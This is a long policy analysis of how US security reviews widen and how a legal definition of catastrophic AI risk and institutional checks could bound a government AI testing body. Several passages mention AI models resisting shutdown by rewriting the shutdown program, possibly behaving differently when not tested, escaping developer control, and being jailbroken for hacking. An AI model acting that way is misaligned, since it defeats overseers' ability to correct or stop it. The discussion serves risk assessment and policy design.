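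Some of the President's usual allies on regulation reached a similar view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify. The free-market James Madison Institute had warned in May that a government that could block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including over what its models may output. RANE objects on commercial grounds. It fears that limits on release and export will slow American developers and help Chinese competitors win foreign customers.

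The evidence for the label is strong for June and July, when the government removed one company's models and then decided when another company could launch widely, but weaker for the following months. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's role resembles a secret regulatory regime, but he does not name the models. Any licensing system would also leave out open-weight models, which the framework reportedly exempts. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the unpublished framework leaves basic points unsettled, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

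Before the export order, many lawyers thought the law would prevent this. A Just Security article argued that the administration could not create a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be right about the law, but the Fable 5 order achieved its purpose within hours, and the department lifted it before any reported ruling. A court can block a permanent licensing rule much more easily than a letter that lasts 18 days or a request that the company accepts.

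The case for the government is that it faced an urgent danger and had no law designed for it. Mayer Brown describes Commerce as using the tools it had, which need not prevent more precise rules later. The order's short duration and the early exemption for organisations that defend infrastructure are consistent with a real emergency measure. VandeHei, despite his comparison to a secret regulator, calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

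An emergency can excuse the speed of these decisions, but officials could still have explained the danger in general terms after a few days and told other developers what would lead to a similar order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do this under existing law by defining the technical features that worry it and publishing them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then check its own model.

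Of the four dimensions of scope, the trigger and the remedies changed far more than the harm. Officials still cited hacking, the narrow harm named in Trump's order, against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and the cryptography request concerned a closely related harm. But within two weeks of the order, a company that had volunteered for tests faced a licence requirement that shut down its product. A narrow official definition of harm would not have prevented this, because Commerce used a separate power that the order left intact.

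Some of the critics want a mandatory system, as long as Congress creates it. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the President. It cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to write such rules. Such a law would openly make some reviews compulsory, as Congress did for certain CFIUS filings in 2018, but companies could challenge decisions against them in court.

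## Why do security reviews widen, and does AI testing share the causes?

Research on bureaucracy, security and regulation suggests six reasons why security reviews grow. Each explains only part of the history of CFIUS and export controls. AI testing shares most of these causes, especially secrecy and the use of old powers poorly suited to a new problem. The table compares each system's original scope with its scope in late 2026.

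| System | Subjects | Harms | Trigger | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS, 1975 | Foreign investment in general | Major effects on "national interests" | The committee chose what to study | None |
| CFIUS, 2026 | Takeovers, some smaller stakes, land near sensitive sites | National security, including personal data, supply chains and technological leadership | Mostly voluntary filing, compulsory for some deals; officials can call in the rest | Conditions, forced sales, prohibition and, once, a golden share |
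| Export controls, 1949 | Scarce and strategic goods leaving the country | Shortages, foreign policy, national security | Compulsory licence | Refusal, penalties |
| Export controls, 2026 | Also source code, services, foreign-made chips and, for 18 days, use of two AI models | Weapons, human rights abuses, loss of a technological lead | Compulsory licence, sometimes imposed by a letter to one company | Refusal, penalties, conditions and, in 2025, a share of sales |
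| AI testing, 2023 | Models from willing developers | AI safety in general | Developer's choice | Published findings |
| AI testing, 2026 | Closed American models above a secret threshold; Chinese models after release | Mainly hacking, with a longer list in the testing centre's remit | Formally voluntary, with export controls in the background | Early government access, release to chosen partners first |

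The three systems grew in different ways. Export licences were compulsory from the beginning, so the trigger for review had little room to widen. CFIUS began with a looser definition of harm than it has now, and the main AI test covers fewer harms than the 2023 institute did. Remedies expanded in all three systems. CFIUS had no presidential veto for its first 13 years. In AI, an export order took two models offline less than three years after the government founded its testing institute, although the order did not come from the testers.

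### An undefined central term

The law professor J. Benton Heath, whom Eichensehr and Hwang quote, writes that the concept of security draws power from combining "fundamental ambiguity with a sense of heightened urgency". Political scientists use the term *securitisation* for a related process, in which officials justify measures that people would otherwise resist, by presenting a problem as a security threat. Without a clear limit on what counts as security, nobody can show that a new harm lies outside a review. Eichensehr and Hwang also cite Harlan Grant Cohen, who warns that national security could become "synonymous with national advantage or disadvantage".

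The U.S. Steel case supports the explanation that security reviews widen because their legal terms are vague. Congress deleted "essential commerce" from the 1988 law but left national security undefined, so Biden could later treat foreign ownership of a steelmaker as a threat in itself. But encryption controls shrank even though officials had an equally vague test for refusing a licence, so vague terms may allow officials to widen a review, but they don't explain why officials would want to.

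The main AI test is defined more narrowly. The White House order directs officials to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which does not obviously cover a model's politics or its developer's market share. The order's stated purpose is broader, pairing national security with "our global AI dominance". The order against Anthropic's Fable 5 relied on export law, which still does not define national security.

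### Gaps that adversaries exploit

A 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation*, which the Cato Institute now publishes, claimed that regulatory systems tend "through a kind of innate logic" to outgrow their early compromises. Security reviews often widen because someone finds a way around a rule and officials extend the rule to stop them.

The controls on Huawei grew this way in 2020, when officials extended them twice to close loopholes in the earlier rules. The golden share in U.S. Steel is a counterexample because there was no loophole to close. CFIUS was reviewing Nippon's whole purchase, and the President could already prohibit it.

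The AI testing framework reportedly exempted open-weight models from the start, which left an obvious gap. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on American press reports, said exempt models might later face review if their abilities improved sharply. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. Outsiders cannot confirm whether it did, because the framework is still secret.

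That extension would be easy to defend, because nobody can recall published weights, but it would bring in much smaller developers. A review can therefore expand far beyond its original scope even when each step has a good reason.

### Blame for missed threats

Economists who study drug regulation have described a bias towards caution. An official who approves a harmful drug faces public anger, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that earlier approval would have saved them. Officials who review deals or exports have similar incentives.

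The Dubai Ports World dispute is a good example of how fear of blame can widen reviews, because it led Congress to make senior officials certify that each cleared deal was safe. In 2009 the law professor David Zaring, whom Eichensehr and Hwang cite, counted 37 in-depth reviews in more than 1,800 filings. CFIUS investigated 172 deals in 2017 alone. Fear of blame was probably not the only cause of the increase, since Chinese investment had also grown and CFIUS generally investigates when a foreign government controls the buyer.

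The 2026 chip sales are a counterexample. The head of BIS reportedly hurried approvals of Nvidia's H200, although he could expect blame if the chips reached the Chinese military. The President wanted the sales, as did Nvidia, one of the world's largest companies. With that much pressure to approve, refusing may be riskier for an official's career than approving.

AI testers face both kinds of pressure. The government finished its hacking tests days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). An official who clears a model has to worry about incidents like these. They don't explain the timing of the tests, though, because the June order had already set the deadline.

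On the other side, the companies waiting for clearance are famous and can complain publicly about every day of delay. A Hoover Institution paper describes the June order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump withdrew. If fear of blame had mainly shaped the order, the broader draft would probably have survived.

### The bargaining power that comes with approval

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a "chokepoint effect", in which a state gains power by controlling access to a crucial point in an economic or information network. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the second Trump administration uses such points to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. If a company needs an official's approval to earn billions of dollars, the official can ask for something in return, which gives the government a reason to require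 approval more often.

The payments that Nvidia and AMD agreed to make from their Chinese sales fit this explanation well, but the review of American investment in China does not. Congress extended that programme to new technologies and countries in 2025, even though Treasury does not approve the investments one by one and so has no approvals to trade.

*Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) offers China as a warning for AI. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year it required companies to register generative AI services and put them through security assessments before offering them to the public. Loesel writes that these requirements began light, but regulators came to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values".

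China's example shows how a filing requirement can become a veto. It is weaker evidence that an American review would come to police opinions, because China already had extensive censorship and its courts do not restrain the government as American courts can. The American government's known requests in June and July 2026 were for delays and restricted access, not for changes to models' political output.

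Companies could still trade concessions for "trusted partner" status, because the June order sets no criteria for it. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. Companies competing for an official's favour may offer concessions before anyone asks for them.

### Secrecy that hides error

If a needless refusal stays secret, nobody outside the government can criticise it, and officials may repeat the mistake. Eichensehr and Hwang point out that secrecy can also leave regulators less informed. Companies that fear an unpredictable review have a reason to leave details out of their main deal documents and public filings, where officials would look. Knowledge of past decisions stays with a few specialist lawyers, who sell it to their clients.

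CFIUS's unexplained claim to jurisdiction over Magnachip, the South Korean chipmaker, is the best example of how secrecy can help reviews widen, because other companies could not tell whether it was an exception or a new rule. But secrecy cannot explain why the 2022 chip controls grew, since BIS published those rules in full, including the numerical thresholds, and still extended them to much weaker chips within three years.

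AI testing is more secretive than the older CFIUS and BIS systems. Both keep individual cases confidential but publish their general rules, while the White House has kept its testing framework from the public. According to Stan, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the groups that asked it to publish. The groups have very different politics, which suggests that the objection is not partisan. Secrecy could hide a review that widens too far, and it could also hide a badly designed test that clears a dangerous model. Both errors become harder to correct, but a missed danger is more likely to come to light eventually, because someone may get hurt.

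### Old powers for new problems

Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, argue that a polarised Congress seldom updates its laws, which leaves agencies to apply old statutes to problems that Congress never considered when it passed them. Their examples are the use of the Clean Air Act against climate change and of a 1935 electric power law in modern electricity markets. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, writes that courts may tolerate this more readily where Congress has shown that it cannot legislate, and that relying on old wording creates a mismatch between the statute and the problem.

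The Fable 5 order had that mismatch, since Commerce used a power over foreigners to respond to a jailbreak that anyone could use. The 2018 CFIUS act is the counterexample, because Congress saw gaps in an old law and wrote a new one. Congress later voted for the outbound investment programme, so it can evidently pass security laws when the subject is China.

Freeman and Spence are fairly optimistic about agencies that adapt old laws. They find that such agencies do not simply "go for broke", and that some even shrink their own jurisdiction to avoid overreaching. The agencies also remain accountable to Congress, the courts and the public. This defence fits the Fable 5 order poorly. The environmental and energy agencies they studied make policy largely through public rules that companies can challenge in court, whereas Commerce sent a private letter under a statute exempt from most of the usual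 procedures. Commerce soon lifted the controls, but the law did not require it to. The same problem is likely to recur because no statute sets rules for testing or restricting AI models.

These explanations apply to different dimensions of scope. Gaps mostly explain why reviews cover new subjects, and an undefined term explains how they come to cover new harms. Bargaining power best explains the stranger remedies. The biggest change in AI testing so far was to its trigger, as a voluntary system came to look compulsory. The use of an old power best explains that change.

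### Was the growth sound adaptation?

Defenders of these systems can point out that Congress voted for much of their growth. It expanded CFIUS's powers in 1988, 2007 and 2018, gave export controls a permanent statute, and passed both the TikTok law and the outbound investment law. It also rejected extensions it thought too broad, including "essential commerce" in 1988 and an economic test in 2007. The threats also changed, as armed forces came to depend on commercial chips and software and foreign governments found uses for personal data that hardly existed in 1975.

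Reviews have also narrowed, which steady drift would not explain. The government freed most encryption exports, repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and exempted a few close allies' investors from some CFIUS rules, adding New Zealand to the list in 2022. Eichensehr and Hwang are wary of the trend toward wider review, but they do not ask Congress to undo the 2018 act. They suggest that it has done enough for now, and mainly want officials to explain more openly what they are protecting and from whom.

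This defence is convincing for most of CFIUS's jurisdiction but less so for export controls, because Congress delegated broad power and officials then chose most of the extensions. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, agencies often rely on authority delegated by an earlier Congress when the current one is inactive. A 2018 vote on export controls is weak evidence of whether legislators in 2026 wanted to restrict the use of a chatbot.

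The law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker see a democratic deficit in such uses of old statutes. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) responds that these uses may let the law evolve to suit the people it now governs. That argument is strongest when those people can see the new interpretation and object to it, as they could with the chip rules, and much weaker for a secret framework.

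Some episodes don't fit the adaptation defence at all. Congress had twice declined to add economic harms to the CFIUS statute, but the golden share gives the government a say over plant closures at a commercial steelmaker. ECRA forbids licence fees, but Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay for permission to sell. The Fable 5 order is harder to judge, because the danger may have been real. Even so, officials probably had to stretch the export rules to cover ordinary customers.

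### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

The difference between AI testing and the older systems that matters most for scope creep is that AI testing needs no foreign party, which makes it more likely to widen. Broadcom escaped CFIUS by becoming American, but an American AI developer has no similar way out. Only the capability threshold separates the largest laboratories from an ordinary software company, and officials can move it. Domestic companies have more political influence and stronger constitutional rights than foreign buyers, but these did little for Anthropic in the hours after the export order arrived.

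Testing also raises a free speech issue. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that courts should give weight to the technology being "a large *language* model". A formal licensing law would face the objection to prior restraint that Bernstein raised about encryption code. But a constitutional right limits officials only if someone sues, and Ball asks who besides the laboratories could. Legion LegalTech, the Fable 5 customer, tried, but Commerce lifted the order a week later.

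Officials may also care what a popular AI model tells people about them, which gives them a temptation to interfere that a wind farm or a steel mill does not. Free speech law makes an openly compulsory system harder to create, but officials could still put informal pressure on companies over content, and this would be difficult to detect. On balance, that makes scope creep less likely in statutes and more likely in private conversations.

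The pace of AI raises the risk further. The Fable 5 order began and ended before a court could rule on it, in much less time than a full CFIUS review can take. Progress in AI can also widen a review without anyone deciding to widen it. If American open-weight models are only a few months behind the best models in hacking, as CAISI found for one Chinese model, a threshold that covers only the best models today could cover many cheaper ones within months.

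The NSA could keep the group small by raising the threshold, but it would have to decide that an ability it recently considered dangerous no longer needs review. Officials who fear blame will be reluctant to do that. The speed of the industry puts some pressure on the government to end delays quickly, as it did with GPT-5.6, but short delays can still become routine.

The government also depends on a few laboratories to cooperate, which gives those laboratories some control over the terms. According to Just Security, cutting the government's planned access to 30 days was critical to winning over the industry. The laboratories know things that officials need to learn early, such as the recent weaknesses in cryptography, and they might share less if the review became too burdensome.

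But the leading AI companies have less reason to resist a review that burdens their competitors more. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. OpenAI may sincerely think these are necessary, but they would also cost a small developer proportionally more. During the encryption dispute, large companies opposed the controls because they were losing sales to foreign competitors, whereas the leading AI companies might prefer to keep a review they helped design. Their cooperation makes heavier burdens on themselves less likely, but it does little to protect the smaller and open-source developers who were mostly absent when the White House presented the framework.

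## Can catastrophic risk be defined narrowly enough to bound a testing body?

A legal definition can keep politics, trade and employment out of AI testing, and definitions in California and New York already come close to doing so. Defining how dangerous a model must be is harder, because testers have to judge how much the model adds to what people can already do.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not set up a testing body, but several other laws and bills have copied its definition of catastrophic risk.

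The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
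- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts largely alone. A criminal who directs a model step by step is arguably providing human oversight, so the definition may not cover the kind of attack that officials feared from Anthropic's Fable 5. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, mostly repeats California's definition but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons, which would cover some help to human hackers.

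New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of harm, but an amendment replaced it with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect in January 2027.

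The amendment made one part of the test easier to meet by requiring only that the developer's activities materially contribute to the harm. The original bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of those activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

In both states, officials cannot add new harms without a vote of the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers, but its review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

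### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition quoted in the Act's *Article 51* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and significantly affect the EU market. The effect can come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It has no minimum number of deaths, and few serious social problems would fall outside the definition. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category".

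The act is more precise about which models it covers. It presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can change that number without a new act.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code specifies four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
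- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- "harmful manipulation", such as using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations or powerful people

These four are only a minimum. Companies that sign the code must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, rights and society. The code's examples include discrimination, environmental damage, "economic security" and "non-human welfare". Its glossary defines "including" as introducing a "non-exhaustive set".

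An open list suits a law meant to protect rights as well as lives, and under the code developers do much of the assessment themselves. But such a list would do little to limit an American testing body whose justification is national security, because officials could connect almost any finding about a popular model to one of these risks.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

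### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill for compulsory federal testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department programme. The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations.

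The programme would measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and deception by an AI system. It also includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

The bill sets no minimum level of harm. It treats control of a system as lost if the system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", so a customer service bot that offered a forbidden refund could meet the definition. For critical infrastructure, the bill uses the Patriot Act definition, which includes the "national economic security" test that Congress kept out of the CFIUS statute.

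The bill limits the programme in other ways. The Energy Secretary could change which systems it covers only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving the change, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But the bill plainly treats testing as a step towards regulation, because the Secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. A commentator in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicted that the programme was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort".

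### The main drafting choices

The number of people a risk must threaten to count as catastrophic is a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but a later Assembly analysis puts it at 50. The two parts of the test are at least similar in size. American regulators often value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which would make 50 deaths equivalent to about $650 million.

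The single-incident requirement may matter more than the numerical threshold. It excludes harms that build up gradually, such as thousands of small frauds. The FRONTIER Act also excludes falls in share value from property damage. Without that rule, a minor cyberattack that frightened investors might pass the $1 billion threshold.

To keep a review narrow, the law has to specify how the harm would happen as well as set a high threshold for its size. With a threshold alone, someone can always predict that a recession or a wave of misinformation will hurt more than 50 people. California's law requires the model to do "any of the following" things on a fixed list, so officials cannot add to the list by interpretation. The CFIUS statute's list of factors is open-ended, which lets officials add more.

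A model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not make an attack much easier. California's definition of catastrophic risk therefore excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer cannot defend its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

That rule has a good reason, because if competing models counted, one company's release of a dangerous capability would excuse all the others. But if they never count, officials can restrict one company's model for a capability its competitors also sell, which was Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order.

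The European code partly solves this problem by letting a developer do less work on a new model if it is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know a lot about the reference model, which probably rules out most competitors' closed models.

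None of these laws or bills expressly excludes political viewpoint, trade advantage or employment. The history of CFIUS suggests including such exclusions, even though a closed list should make them unnecessary. When Congress deleted "essential commerce" in 1988, it did not expressly rule out economic harms, and later presidents brought some of them back. By contrast, IEEPA's express exemption for informational materials stopped the first TikTok ban.

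Legislators also tend to put different AI problems in the same bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act combines voluntary model testing, a study of content moderation, and disclosure rules for mass layoffs caused by AI. These may all be worth doing, but a testing body does not need to do every one.

### A short definition

A law based on these choices might read as follows:

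> The body may test AI models only for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute substantially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only three kinds of contribution count: (1) helping someone make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone do so; or (3) escaping or resisting the control of the people responsible for the model. A contribution is substantial only if the model adds significantly to what people can do with other public sources, including AI models that anyone can download. If a competing closed model has the same ability, the body must report the same risk for both. The body may not assess a model's political views, its effect on employment, or the commercial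 position of any company or country.

Unlike California's definition, this one covers human hackers who use a model. But it omits California's list of ordinary crimes, so it would miss a model that ran a huge extortion scheme without hacking anyone or escaping control.

The rule counts downloadable models as part of what people already have, because restricting a closed model does little good if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. It excludes closed models, because their developers can still fix or withdraw them. The list of reportable dangers would shrink as downloadable models improved, but the body could still report a new downloadable model that went beyond the existing ones.

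Testers cannot know whether a model passes the threshold until they test it, so the three routes would limit what they test for, and the threshold would limit what they could report as a catastrophic risk. The definition would bind only this body, not the officials who run export controls.

### Five invented findings

The table shows how five findings would probably fare under the existing texts and the short definition.

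| Finding | California and New York | EU code | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Short definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | Covered if expert-level | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if the help is substantial |
| A bypass that exposes hacking skill competitors already offer | Probably not, if a person directs the attack | Covered if the attacks could be large | Probably covered | Depends on the competitors |
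| Censorship in a foreign model | Not covered | Doubtful | Possibly covered | Excluded |
| Predicted job losses | Not covered | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Excluded |
| Resistance to shutdown | Only with a risk of mass harm | Covered | Covered | Only with a risk of mass harm |

Suppose testers ask two groups of biology students to carry out the laboratory steps for making a dangerous virus, using a harmless substitute. Students with an AI model complete 40% of the steps, while students with only a search engine complete 15%. The subject of this test clearly falls within the definition of catastrophic risk.

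Deciding whether the result shows a catastrophic risk requires judgement. Experts could disagree about whether an improvement of 25 percentage points is significant, and about how well classroom success predicts a real attack. The developer might say that all the information was already public, but that would be a weak defence if it was scattered across hundreds of papers and the model turned it into a working plan. The body could reduce these disputes by publishing in advance how large an improvement it considers significant.

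Suppose a jailbreak makes a closed model find software flaws that three competing models also find. If anyone can download one of those three, the jailbreak adds little risk, and the testing body should not report it as catastrophic. If all three are closed, the finding can count as a catastrophic risk, but the body must report the same risk for all four models. This would prevent it from singling out one company.

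The definition includes no method for showing that two models have the same ability. One demonstration would not be enough, so testers would need to run all four models on the same large set of tasks. If the flaws they found were all minor, none of the models would come near the threshold.

The testing body must not score censorship in a foreign model, such as a Chinese model's refusal to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, however strongly officials object to it. This exclusion would have ruled out the tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives that the government's testing centre ran on Chinese models in 2025.

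A difficult variation would be a model that wrote less secure code for users who mentioned Tibet. Testers could examine that code as a possible aid to cyberattacks, measuring its flaws rather than the model's opinion about Tibet.

Because of the exclusion, the short definition does not cover mass manipulation by a foreign government, although the European code does. Another agency would have to study that danger.

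Predicted job losses are the easiest case to exclude. Suppose economists at the testing body estimate that a model will eliminate 200,000 accounting jobs. The losses would not come from a single incident or any of the listed routes, lost wages are not property damage, and the definition's last paragraph excludes employment. The Labor Department could make the same estimate without claiming that it concerned national security.

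The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is less clear. It lists civil liberties, competition "and" labour markets, which literally means that all three must be harmed, but officials who wanted to study effects on jobs would probably read the "and" as "or".

Suppose that in 8 out of 100 test runs, a model rewrites the program that would shut it down. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, this is an adverse incident regardless of what the model could do next. Under the short definition, testers may investigate it, but they can report a catastrophic risk only if the model could plausibly go on to cause mass harm. Resisting shutdown is much more serious in a model that can break into hospital networks than in a weak model in a sealed test environment, where it may be only a nuisance.

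This case requires the most judgement. The model may have misunderstood an instruction to finish its task, or it may behave differently when it is not being tested. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or injury. A testing body could similarly publish the shutdown result as a warning without calling it a catastrophic risk.

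### Dangers that are not on the list

The main objection to a closed list is that it covers only dangers that legislators have thought of. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says California will have to respond to possible "recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over AI research completely and may then improve very quickly. The short definition would not cover this until the improved model threatened to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or to escape control, by which time a warning might come too late. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly describes AI as changing "faster than prescriptive rules can track".

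Leaving a danger off the list matters more if the list also limits the government's power to act. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm above roughly California's threshold. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

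Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in limiting when the government can block its products. Hashim's criticism applies less to a list that only limits testing, since other agencies would keep their powers. An imminence requirement would also make little sense for a testing body, because testing is meant to find dangers early.

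Congress could amend the list to cover new dangers. Voters could then see who had expanded the body's work and why, but each amendment could take years. Congress passed its last two major CFIUS laws 11 years apart, and even its quicker vote on outbound investment came more than two years after that programme began. A quicker method could be to apply the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's rule for redefining covered systems to harms as well. Officials would then write the proposed addition, and Congress would only have to approve it.

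The alternative is to let officials add a danger immediately but temporarily. Under American drug law, the government can ban a new drug for two years in an emergency, with a possible one-year extension, while it considers a permanent ban. In 2018 it used this power to ban a whole group of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. Legislators had to vote to keep the ban from expiring, although they were likely to keep a temporary ban on something frightening.

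Temporary additions to the testing list could cause scope creep if officials could renew them, as presidents renewed the emergencies behind export controls. An addition should therefore end after a year unless Congress adopts it, and officials should not be able to add the same danger again under another name. They should be able to add only new routes to catastrophe, without lowering the threshold or removing an exclusion. For example, they could add AI systems that design more powerful successors without human review, but not job losses.

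The FRONTIER Act has a similar one-way rule for developers. It lets officials raise its computing and financial thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but not lower them.

Temporary additions seem better for a testing body, with a vote in Congress needed to make them permanent. If Congress fails to act, though, a real danger could drop off the list after a year. Developers and outside researchers could keep testing for it, but they might not have the government's classified knowledge or its access to unreleased models.

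## Which institutional checks could keep a testing body within its limits?

Quick access to a court is probably the most important check, because the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took effect within hours and ended before any reported ruling. It would also help if the people who test a model applied public rules and did not decide whether to restrict it. But officials could avoid all these checks by using export-control powers instead, so a testing law has to limit those powers too. Several bills in Congress contain some of these checks, but none had become law by early December 2026.

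### Separating the threshold, the tests and the decision

The NSA helps set the hacking threshold and also decides which models exceed it, so no outsider can notice if the threshold is badly chosen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that outside organisations run for the government. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors test cloud services before federal agencies use them. However, FedRAMP's assessors usually take their fees from the companies they assess.

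The Federation concedes that another step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

Those contracts are also a weakness, because the centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court. A civilian sponsor would be better. In 1974 Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department so that it could investigate accidents without answering to the department that regulated the airlines. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them.

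Some of the bills would use government-licensed private assessors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a different plan for private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent. The White House is already moving towards outside audits without a new law. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

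### Public rules and secret test questions

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function, so a company that runs a regional power grid might qualify regardless of its politics. Officials could still favour some companies over others, but a company they turned down could point to the criterion it met.

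The same approach could work for the tests. A public rule might cover any model that takes over a simulated network of a certain size in at least half its attempts. The network itself would stay secret, so developers could not train a model to fail on it.

Publishing the rule would let a developer aim for a score just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Testers could make this harder by changing the network often. If they wanted to change the rule, they would have to explain why publicly, so it would be harder to change quietly than a secret threshold.

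### Deadlines with release by default

An official who wants to stop a model without taking responsibility for a refusal can keep asking for more time. Under a deadline with release by default, the developer may go ahead unless officials object by a certain day. In American drug regulation, for example, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects. The June order has no such deadline for public release.

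A model could get through because nobody had time to test it. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a testing requirement has force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With its current budget, the centre could easily fall behind if several companies released models in the same month.

Officials might also press companies to withdraw and resubmit, as often happens at CFIUS. A law could allow one extension of perhaps 15 days if a senior official gives written reasons. There would still be some risk that a model is released untested, but if the default were refusal, an underfunded agency could block the whole industry.

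### Limits on sharing test data

Testers may see an unreleased model with some of its safeguards switched off and read its developer's account of its weaknesses. Other agencies would find this information useful. The NSA might want the model's best hacking methods, and the Pentagon might want evidence for a contract dispute. If they could use the data freely, testing would serve more purposes even if the tests stayed the same.

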